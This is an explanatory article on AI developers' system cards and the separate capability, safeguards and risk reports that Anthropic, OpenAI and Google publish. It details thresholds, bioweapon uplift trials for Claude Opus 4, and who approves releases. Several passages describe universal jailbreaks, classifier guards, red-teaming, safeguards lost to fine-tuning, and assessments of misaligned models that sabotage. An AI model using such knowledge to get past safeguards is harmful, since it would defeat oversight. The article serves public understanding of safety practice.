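# Separate capability, safeguards and risk reports published alongside AI system cards

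## What is a system card, and what was published with a model before 2025?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, where it fails, how the developer tested it and what safeguards it has. Some developers, including Google, use the older name "model card". Until 2024, the card also contained nearly all the public evidence on the most serious questions about a model, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon. Between October 2024 and late 2025, some developers introduced separate reports on those questions and then began to publish them. Most of this history involves three companies: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, which makes Gemini.

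Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publishes a system card for each significant new model, describing the model's "capabilities, limitations, evaluations, and intended use cases". Anthropic's cards also cover protections against misuse, which are not on that list.

Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), the card for Claude 3, is a fairly typical example. It says that the models do well at writing and coding, that they might assist a lawyer or doctor but should not replace one, and that Anthropic forbids their use for surveillance or political campaigning. It also reports dozens of benchmark scores. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the family, got about 50% on a hard set of graduate-level science questions, where specialists score 60 to 80%. The card explains that automatic systems watch for prompts that break Anthropic's usage policy, that a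 flagged prompt makes the model answer more cautiously, and that the company blocks the worst prompts. It lists known faults, including invented facts and weaker results in less common languages. The material on bioweapons and cyberattacks appears around page 25, between the benchmarks and the tests for social bias.

Cards have since expanded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 added a detailed assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 2026, still opens its summary with test results under the company's safety policy, so the separate reports have not removed those results from the card. Both names also remain in use. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its card for Claude Opus 4.6, then four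 days later wrote "model card" in the note on another correction.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google has a Frontier Safety Framework. The common idea is to define a dangerous level of ability before any model has it, then test each new model against that definition. This level is called a capability threshold, or a critical capability level in Google's framework. A model that reaches one needs stronger protections.

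Anthropic calls its sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the default for all its models until May 2025, consists of cards, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 Standard is a much stronger set of defences against misuse and theft. Before October 2024 a level could also describe a model, which is why older Anthropic documents contain phrases like "ASL-2 model". Since then it has meant only the protections.

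The CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, shows how this works. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic judges whether the help is significant by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In both cases they have money and up to a year, but no specialist knowledge at the start. Nobody could run that experiment as described, and Anthropic concedes in a footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. It also says it is unsure exactly where to set the threshold, and it doesn't publish its list of specific worrying abilities because it considers the list too sensitive.

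Anthropic therefore uses proxy tests. For Claude 3 Opus, people below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, some with the model and some with Google alone. The warning threshold was a gain in accuracy of more than 25% from using the model. Another was a 25% improvement over an earlier model, Claude 2.1, on either of two question sets, one about harmful biological knowledge and one about virus design. Opus crossed neither threshold. With its safeguards removed, the model saved people time and gave what Anthropic believed was a minor gain in accuracy; with safeguards on, it did neither. Anthropic had deliberately set the thresholds low, so that crossing one would start a discussion among experts rather than settle the matter. On some experimental tests of biological design, Opus did worse than its weaker predecessor, which Anthropic took as a hint that it had not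 drawn out everything the model could do. Researchers call this drawing-out "elicitation", and it is a persistent problem for all such tests because a low score may reflect either a weak model or poor elicitation.

By 2025 the procedure was more elaborate. Anthropic ran a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. That meant either a gain on automated tests equivalent to four times the training computation, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The assessors then had to

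- map the ways in which attackers might use the model;
- run tests that would give strong evidence of missing skills;
- try to get dangerous help out of a version without refusal training, using the tools a realistic attacker would have;
- forecast how far scores might rise before the next round.

All of this served one claim, that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold.

If Anthropic cannot make that claim convincingly, the policy's most important rule requires it to treat the model as having crossed the threshold, even when no test shows that it has. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic expects a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot rule out the danger. That period began in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic science backgrounds who tried to develop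 such weapons, and it activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

After such a decision, Anthropic must build several layers of defence for the model that the public uses, and show through red-teaming (attacks by testers playing the adversary) that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently. It must also find and fix successful jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its refusals, before they add much to anyone's ability to do harm. Anthropic must strongly protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards. This protection must work against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-backed hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. The requirement does not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. The company expected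 the security work alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees. It must also check that the model has not come near the next threshold, CBRN-4, which is about substantial help to state weapons programmes. If the protections fall short, Anthropic has to restrict the model.

These are the terms of the policy in force from May 2025 to February 2026. Anthropic then rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has chapters on risk reports and an appendix of notes on the ASLs. Version 3.4 has applied since 8 July 2026.

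### Where the results appeared before 2025

Developers mostly reported them inside the card. The Claude 3 card of March 2024 gives the biological results above and also a cyber test. To reach the cyber threshold, a model had to succeed in at least one of five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert task, and security researchers had to judge that the successful attempts showed real intuition. Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one task of finding a vulnerability, but it had needed substantial hints, and the advisers judged that it had not passed. Anthropic added that its results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". When it upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and released Claude 3.5 Haiku that autumn, it described its biological, cyber and autonomy testing in a supplement to the same card, the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*.

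OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described a scorecard that graded models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. In the CBRN category, "medium" meant meaningfully better help for people who were already experts, and "high" included help that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat. OpenAI graded each category before and after protections. It could release a model only if the grades after protections were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. A scorecard is compact and easy to compare across models, but a grade alone gives an outsider little to check. OpenAI later renamed the scorecard "Capabilities Reports" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, added Safeguards Reports, and committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release.

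Anthropic also produced two rather different "overviews", one for Claude 3 Opus and one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it referred readers to them for information about its past assessments.

Anthropic published the Claude 3 Opus overview as a separate document, *Responsible Scaling Policy Evaluations Report – Claude 3 Opus*, in May 2024, two months after the card, and announced it in a post, *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*. Anthropic adapted it from a report that its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, had received before the model's release. In the report, a red line marked an ability that would call for ASL-3 protections. A yellow line marked success on an easier test, chosen so that a model would cross the yellow line before the red one. If a model crossed a yellow line, Anthropic had to pause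 training and deployment until it had better protections, or new tests showing that the model was still below the red line.

The yellow line for autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, was a success rate of at least 50% on five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as solving a task. In the report, Anthropic's teams also estimated that Claude 3 Opus, which was already on sale, had a roughly 30% chance of crossing the autonomy yellow line with three more months of better elicitation and no further pretraining (the main, most expensive stage of training). They gave the same figure for crossing at least one CBRN yellow line, and 5% for cyber. In the comments under the post, an Anthropic employee who had helped make the estimates warned against reading much confidence into the 30%, since part of the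 uncertainty was about which yellow lines the company would use next time.

The autonomy line caused a dispute. *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted* (ARA is short for autonomous replication and adaptation) argued that the 2023 policy had made the same score a sufficient condition for ASL-3, and that Anthropic had therefore demoted a binding threshold to a warning without amending its policy. The critic withdrew the charge after another reader pointed out that the 2023 policy tied the threshold to a whole range of tasks and offered the five only as placeholders. That reader still thought the yellow line was a poor one, and the arithmetic supports this. If the five tasks are a random draw from the range, a model that can do exactly half of all such tasks will solve two or fewer of the five about half the time, and so fall below a line it should have reached.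 Allowing ten attempts per task partly compensates for this. Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that the old policy had been ambiguous about the placeholder tasks.

The Claude 3.5 Sonnet overview seems never to have been a separate document. The most likely candidate is a one-page section headed "Safety Evaluations Overview" in Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024. The new model had not improved enough on Claude 3 Opus to trigger the full testing protocol, so Anthropic ran these tests voluntarily. They covered CBRN knowledge and help to non-experts, hacking challenges, and writing working software. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did an initial exploration of its autonomy. Anthropic reported that risk-relevant abilities had risen since Claude 3 Opus, but that the model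 had stayed below numerical "thresholds of concern" and was therefore an ASL-2 model. The section gives neither the thresholds nor the scores, so outside readers could not check this conclusion. The Claude 3 card had given at least some of the figures.

In its October 2024 update, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. An internal capability report had recorded these gaps, and Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated a model. The new version of the policy, issued the same day, formally required capability reports and safeguards reports.

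The table lists the resulting kinds of document in order of first publication. System cards predate any safety framework, so the first row has an early card from Anthropic. The safeguards documents for Claude Opus 4 appeared in May 2025, Anthropic (2025) finalised its pilot risk report in October, and Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro followed in November.

| Kind of document | First public example | Date | Question it answers |
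|---|---|---|---|
| System card (or model card) | Anthropic's *Model Card and Evaluations for Claude Models* (an early example) | July 2023 | What is this model, what can it do, and how did the developer test it? |
| Capability report | Anthropic's evaluations report on Claude 3 Opus, a forerunner that predates the name | May 2024 | How close is the model to each capability threshold? |
| Safeguards report | Anthropic's ASL-3 documents for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Do the protections meet the required standard? |
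| Risk report on one model | Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 | October 2025 | How much risk remains, given the model's abilities, behaviour and protections? |
| Framework report | Google's Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | How did the model do against the developer's critical capability levels? |
| Company-wide risk report | Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3.0 of its policy | February 2026 | How much risk do all the company's deployed models pose together? |

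## What are capability reports and safeguards reports for, and who acts on them?

Anthropic created capability reports and safeguards reports for the people inside the company who decide whether to release a model. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made both compulsory from 15 October 2024. In a capability report, staff argue that a model is far enough from every capability threshold to stay under its current protections. In a safeguards report, they argue that stronger protections meet the standard required for a threshold. Anthropic said that collecting all the evidence in one place would give decision makers "a more complete picture of the overall level of risk" and make it easier to get feedback.

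The 2023 policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Anthropic dropped that approach because fixed tests could miss new dangers or flag a model long before it was dangerous, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Without a fixed score, somebody has to weigh the evidence and reach a judgement, which the reports are meant to support.

### From tests to a capability report

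Anthropic writes a capability report only after a full assessment. It runs this assessment when a model meets one of the triggers described in section 1, or when the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, asks for it. A smaller upgrade needs no further testing.

The report has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, even with improvements that outsiders could readily make, such as better prompts, fine-tuning, and software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic counts any improvement that a moderately resourced group could make without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. It allows for these improvements because, in the months after the tests, a customer might improve the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning products, or a thief might improve a stolen copy. Anthropic says the effects are very difficult to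 estimate.

The assessment has four parts: threat models, tests, elicitation and forecasts. All but the forecasts must meet a demanding standard of proof. For the threat models, staff must list the most likely routes to catastrophe and make a compelling case that the routes they haven't tested carry no substantial risk. That claim covers dangers nobody at the company has thought of, so it is probably the hardest to support. For the tests, staff must explain why the model got the results it did and check that any failure came from a lack of ability rather than a badly designed test. They must also consider the findings of outside evaluators where those exist.

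For elicitation, staff must at least fine-tune the test copy to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They then have to argue that attackers with more resources than the testers would still not get useful enough results. For the forecasts, they informally estimate how much common techniques will improve and how the model will score in the next round of tests. The old policy set exact figures, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold safety margin. Anthropic removed them, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin.

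The decision then goes through these steps, ideally within about a month of the model triggering the assessment:

1. Staff compile the capability report, with the findings, the argument and a recommendation on release.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds, and settle any questions about release.
3. Internal teams and outside experts comment on the report and on the decision. Usually this is to improve the method for next time. On high-stakes questions, the two executives "will likely" ask for comments before they decide.
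4. If the executives choose to release, they send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

If a model is just below a threshold, the officer may also limit how much further Anthropic trains it before stronger protections are in place.

Version 2.0 set thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research. It set none for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to monitor them by consulting experts, running specialised tests before or after release, and recording notable results alongside its capability reports. In March 2025 it added CBRN-4 and split the research threshold in two. A model reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI itself. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used in training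 grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of about 3. Together these make roughly 35-fold a year. Two years of such progress is 35 squared, or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000, so a model would reach AI R&D-5 if it led to a thousandfold gain in a single year.

Nobody can test for that directly, so the policy allowed Anthropic to conclude that a model was below both research thresholds if it could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This argument is sound as long as models fail the easier test. Once a model passes it, the company has to examine the thresholds themselves, and it becomes much harder to show that the model is below them. By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, but admitted that ruling the threshold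 out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### The affirmative case and the burden of proof

Anthropic calls the argument in these reports an "affirmative case". Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) traced the idea to the safety cases that high-reliability industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI still treated them as an aspiration for AI, because the new abilities that emerge as models improve make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

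The word "affirmative" matters because a reassuring test result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. A company that needed proof of danger before acting could treat every such result as good news. Anthropic's rule, introduced in section 1, reverses this burden of proof.

Anthropic defines a capability report as a document attesting that a model is far enough from each threshold. If the case for that is weak, the company moves on to safeguards reports instead of issuing a capability report with a worrying conclusion.

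Anthropic also uses the term "affirmative case" for an argument about how much danger remains once a model has crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, requires staff to identify the most immediate risks from such a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, then explain how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. The evidence would cover the model's abilities, its behaviour and protections such as monitoring. Anthropic's later risk reports on sabotage grew out of this requirement.

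### The safeguards report

Staff write a separate safeguards report for each set of protections that a threshold requires. CBRN-3 requires two, one on preventing misuse and one on preventing theft of the weights. AI R&D-4 requires only the report on theft, plus the affirmative case on misalignment.

The misuse report covers the layers of defence, red-teaming and jailbreak repair described in section 1, along with several other requirements. Staff must decide beforehand what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted level of risk, and review its performance regularly. They must set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and show that vetting, access controls and logs make up for the missing safeguards. They must also document how the protections work when another company, such as a cloud provider, hosts the model.

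Anthropic did not fix the number of red-teaming hours, the testers' level of access or the result that counts as failure, because the right standard depends on how well the company can detect and repair jailbreaks. According to a footnote, the tests may be difficult or impossible to pass if the developer releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without checks, since fine-tuning can probably remove the safeguards. On that reasoning, a company could hardly write a successful safeguards report for an open-weight model that had crossed CBRN-3.

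The security report is based on an analysis of likely attackers and their methods, established security standards, and plans for audits. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its risk assessment, sampling to see whether its controls work, and regular test attacks by well-known outside experts. As with misuse, the report must cover any partner's systems where the model runs.

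The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on safeguards reports in the same way as on capability reports, with the same steps for comments and for notifying the board and the Trust. Version 2.0 promised the board the capability report here, evidently meaning the safeguards report, and Version 2.2 corrects this. The executives must also re-approve the protections at least once a year. Capability reports have no yearly renewal, although new assessments replace them as models improve. The yearly check makes sense because defences can weaken even when the model has not changed, for example when attackers find a new kind of jailbreak.

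### A worked example

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that is due for a full assessment. It recruits 30 people with undergraduate science degrees and asks each to plan the production of a known pathogen. Half have the internet, and the other half also have a copy of the model that does not refuse. Biologists mark the plans out of 100. They advise that a plan scoring under 35 would almost certainly fail and one over 60 might well work. The internet group averages 25 and the model group 45. (The numbers here are invented, and a real assessment would combine many such tests.)

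The staff have to argue that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even with the improvements that outsiders could make. A score of 45 makes that hard to argue, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. With only 15 people in each group, the true average could be well above 45. If the staff forecast that better tools will add 10 points before the next assessment, the expected score is 55, which is close to 60. They could run a larger trial to settle the question. If the score came out at 30, they could write the capability report and the model could stay under ASL-2. If it came out at 45 again, they could not make the argument, and Anthropic would have to act as though the model had crossed CBRN-3.

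The inconclusive result now triggers two safeguards reports, one on misuse and one on security. It also requires a second round of assessment, this time against CBRN-4, the threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes. The staff can probably write a capability report for that higher threshold, since a model that brings novices to 45 out of 100 is presumably far from transforming the work of a state's expert team. The company can release the model if all three documents convince the two executives.

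If the protections are not ready, the executives may approve temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as passing biology questions to a weaker model or keeping the weights on an isolated network. They must share this plan with the board and the Trust. If temporary measures are not enough, Anthropic must replace the model with one below the threshold until the misuse protections are ready, and delete the weights if it cannot secure them. It expected to need such steps rarely. It must also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard is in place. Training can then resume even if the misuse protections are unfinished.

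Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 Standard as a precaution.

### What leaves the company

Anthropic promised to publish "summaries of related Capability and Safeguards reports when we deploy a model", with sensitive details removed, rather than the full reports. It also promised updates on its assessment plans at least every 6 to 12 months. For a model it did not release publicly, it expected to share the results with a US government body instead. Ordinary employees would also get summaries, and a smaller group would get versions with minimal redactions so that they could raise technical concerns.

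A full report can record weaknesses that a brief summary could easily leave out. In October 2024, in its first review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, a weakness that an internal capability report had recorded (see Section 1). Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the error favours release. Anthropic also found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. It considered the risk minimal in every case, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance.

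### OpenAI's version

OpenAI adopted the same pair of documents six months later in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and acknowledged in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's. The Capabilities Reports replaced the scorecard described in section 1, and the Safeguards Reports were new.

The scorecard had graded each model before and after protections. OpenAI now called rerunning the ability tests on the protected model a "flawed approach" to measuring protections. A model that refuses a test question will get a low score, but the score gives little idea of whether a determined attacker could get around the refusal, so protections need their own tests.

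OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before release. A Capabilities Report contains the results and any observations that affect how to read them. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert testers.

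OpenAI's written framework sets a weaker burden of proof. If the automated scores stay below their warning levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. The framework does not require unresolved doubt to be treated as a crossing, although OpenAI does treat any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. In practice, OpenAI has since reasoned much as Anthropic does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the highest level of cyber ability in its upcoming model Astra. Later that month, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

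A Safeguards Report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It describes the protections against each one, gives evidence of how well they work, assesses the remaining risk, and states any notable limitations. OpenAI might argue that a malicious user cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitors would catch the misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it might argue that the model lacks the means to cause harm, that it cannot act on its own for long enough to do so, or that its values are sound. One report can cover many releases, because OpenAI's framework applies only when a model might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses.

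In this document, Anthropic's staff have to argue that the protections satisfy a list of requirements, while OpenAI's have to assess the remaining risk. OpenAI's approach is closer to what a decision maker needs to know, but the result is harder to check because there is no list to check it against. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. Both companies reserved the right to lower their requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protections, provided they said so publicly.

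OpenAI has also promised to publish information about the reports. For major releases, this covers the scope of its testing, the results in each category and the reasons for its decision. For models above the "high" threshold, it also includes information on the protections, redacted or summarised where necessary.

### The author is also the judge

The main objection to both systems is that the company that writes the case also decides whether it succeeds, and stands to gain if it does. A burden of proof works in court because someone other than the prosecution decides whether it has been met. Anthropic's rule that doubt counts against release is strict on paper, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how much doubt there is. The officer isn't independent of the process either, since they oversee the whole policy, approve the reports and interpret any ambiguous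 wording. When the reports became compulsory, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, replacing Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and its chief technology officer.

Under the policy, these two people approve or reject an argument that their staff have already put together, so they cannot simply declare a model safe. But the staff work for them, and an argument has no score that an outsider could check afterwards. The requirements can also change. In May 2025, when Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Standard, version 2.2 narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that the attacks it feared at the CBRN-3 threshold need many people to have an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak would bring about more easily than a theft. That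 is plausible, but the change made a security report easier to write shortly before the company needed one.

Anthropic's main answers to the objection are comments and notice. Internal teams comment on every report. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to the board. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The policy allows Anthropic to seek outside expert advice before a final decision but does not require it.

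At OpenAI, a named committee advises on the decision but doesn't make it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the committee's participation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." This is a fair reading of the text, although the board can reverse a decision, which Mowshowitz mentions but discounts. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI's preparedness team, the advisory committee, the leadership and the board each to have a veto, and pointed out that outside testing and expert opinions were also optional.

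Anthropic must show the report to its board and the Trust before it goes ahead, but its policy gives neither an explicit veto. OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a decision, and its safety committee can demand reports, but the framework does not guarantee that either will see the reports before the release. Neither policy lets anyone outside the company stop a release.

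## What did Anthropic publish alongside the Claude Opus 4 system card?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. Their system card is about 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic published two 25-page reports at the same time. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how and why the company applied the ASL-3 Standard to Opus 4. The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the redacted version of an internal document, gives the detailed argument that the new protections against misuse are good enough.

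The procedure described in section 2 also called for a capability report and a second safeguards report, on theft of the weights. Anthropic has published neither for Claude Opus 4, and its log of policy updates, which runs to August 2026, lists neither. It did publish the capability findings, in chapter 7 of the system card, and about eight pages on security, in the activation report. Anthropic had promised only summaries, so not publishing the full reports is within its policy.

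According to the card, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which runs the tests for dangerous abilities, wrote the capability report, and its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed and criticised it. The report included scores for every version of the models that the company had tested during training, while the card mostly gives scores for the final models. The executives therefore saw more scores than the public did, and possibly more worrying ones, since different versions were strongest in different areas.

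### What the tests found

Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous ability from tests that can confirm it. Most of the tests are of the first kind, which are fairly easy, so a model that fails one clearly lacks the ability. Showing that a model has crossed a threshold takes much harder tests, typically trials with human participants.

One such trial strongly influenced the decision. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic calls each Claude group's average divided by the internet group's average "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested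 that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower line, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule the danger out. That seems right, since an average of 70% would have reached the line and the margin of error on the 63% was 13 points. The upper line could not have been reached, because with the internet group at 25%, an uplift of 5 would need an average of 125%. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper line, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would need an average of 105% if it means the gap between the two averages. So the trial could raise concern about Opus 4, but it could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. Every participant also made errors that Anthropic classed as critical failures.

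Other biological tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Warning lines | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift over internet group) | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Under 50% rules out; over 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

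Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one of the two virology tasks, in which the model worked through a long process for acquiring a pathogen. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain points on the way to a weapon, but still made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. On the knowledge questions, it did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them, although Anthropic considers the grading of that test unreliable.

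The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to defend. Both of the model's virology scores fall in the range where Anthropic's own rules call for more evaluation. The company kept it under ASL-2 protections because its uplift in the trial was close to the 1.53 of Sonnet 3.7 and because Deloitte's testers found the two models similar. However, the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one Anthropic released. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, Greenblatt (2025), a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, doubted that Anthropic could rule out the threshold for Sonnet 4 or other models weaker than Opus 4. He noted that models already outscored expert virologists on some of the best available tests.

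Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, which has no pass mark, Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, a difference within the margin of error. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the threshold used to rule out the danger. An outside expert spent two days on weapons design with Opus 4 and found it about as capable as its predecessor. The evidence is fairly thin, and Anthropic called its work on this threat model preliminary, but none of the results suggested that Opus 4 was close to CBRN-4.

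In tests of AI research ability, Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard software problems, below the 50% warning threshold. It passed the warning threshold for a data-cleaning task, which Anthropic then stopped using as a test. Every researcher in an internal survey agreed that the model could not do the work of an entry-level colleague.

Anthropic ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on the British and American AI safety institutes for chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration does the nuclear testing and gives Anthropic only high-level results, which the company does not publish. Anthropic also withheld some of its biological thresholds and scores, but shared the complete assessment with its outside testers.

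### Why Anthropic acted without proof

After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if tests had not yet shown that it needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were required, and it expected to need practice in running them. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic had not determined whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

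Anthropic presented the decision as erring on the side of caution, which its policy allows. That description fits the early start better than the decision itself, because the policy's burden of proof (see section 1) made the protections compulsory once the tests had left room for doubt. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further testing cleared Opus 4. The protections have outlasted the policy that introduced them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the 2026 policy keeps at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

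### What "robust" means

The policy requires protections that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The first chapter of the safeguards report explains what this means. Anthropic argues that a numerical target is impossible because nobody has real-world statistics on AI-assisted weapons. Instead, it aims to identify the most obvious and likely ways AI could help individuals make and use such weapons, and to put significant obstacles in their way.

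Anthropic's main reason is that when it wrote the standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer nearly any forbidden question in a field. It took the standard's purpose to be ending that situation. It rejected stricter readings that would require it to block even very unlikely paths or stop every attempt. The policy has rules for repairing broken defences, which would make no sense if the defences had to be perfect. Anthropic also thought the burdens of extreme restrictions would outweigh the benefits.

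This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but Anthropic does not discuss an intermediate reading. The red-teaming requirement (see section 1) sets the bar at "highly unlikely", which is stricter than "significant obstacles". A lock that takes an expert 50 hours to pick is a significant obstacle, but whether it makes a burglary highly unlikely depends on how many experts are trying and whether one of them publishes the method. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to read it and judged that it had met it.

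### The threat model and the layers of defence

Anthropic based its threat model on consultations with Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and experts at a workshop of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic assumes that people without expertise would need weeks or months to develop a weapon and would have to ask the model dozens of questions. An attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that works across the whole subject and leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and its defences aim mainly to make such jailbreaks rare.

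Anthropic admits that the assumption could be wrong, because someone might get a good plan from the model in a short session and then carry it out over months without further help. It thinks this is less likely but has no confident estimate of how likely it is, and provisionally leaves it out of the main analysis. Readers cannot check this choice because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal to avoid encouraging attempts.

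Besides the refusal training that all its models receive, Anthropic uses these layers:

- **Classifier guards.** Separate language models read what goes into and comes out of Opus 4 and block a narrow range of dangerous content in real time. Anthropic calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list, or "constitution", of forbidden, borderline and harmless uses.
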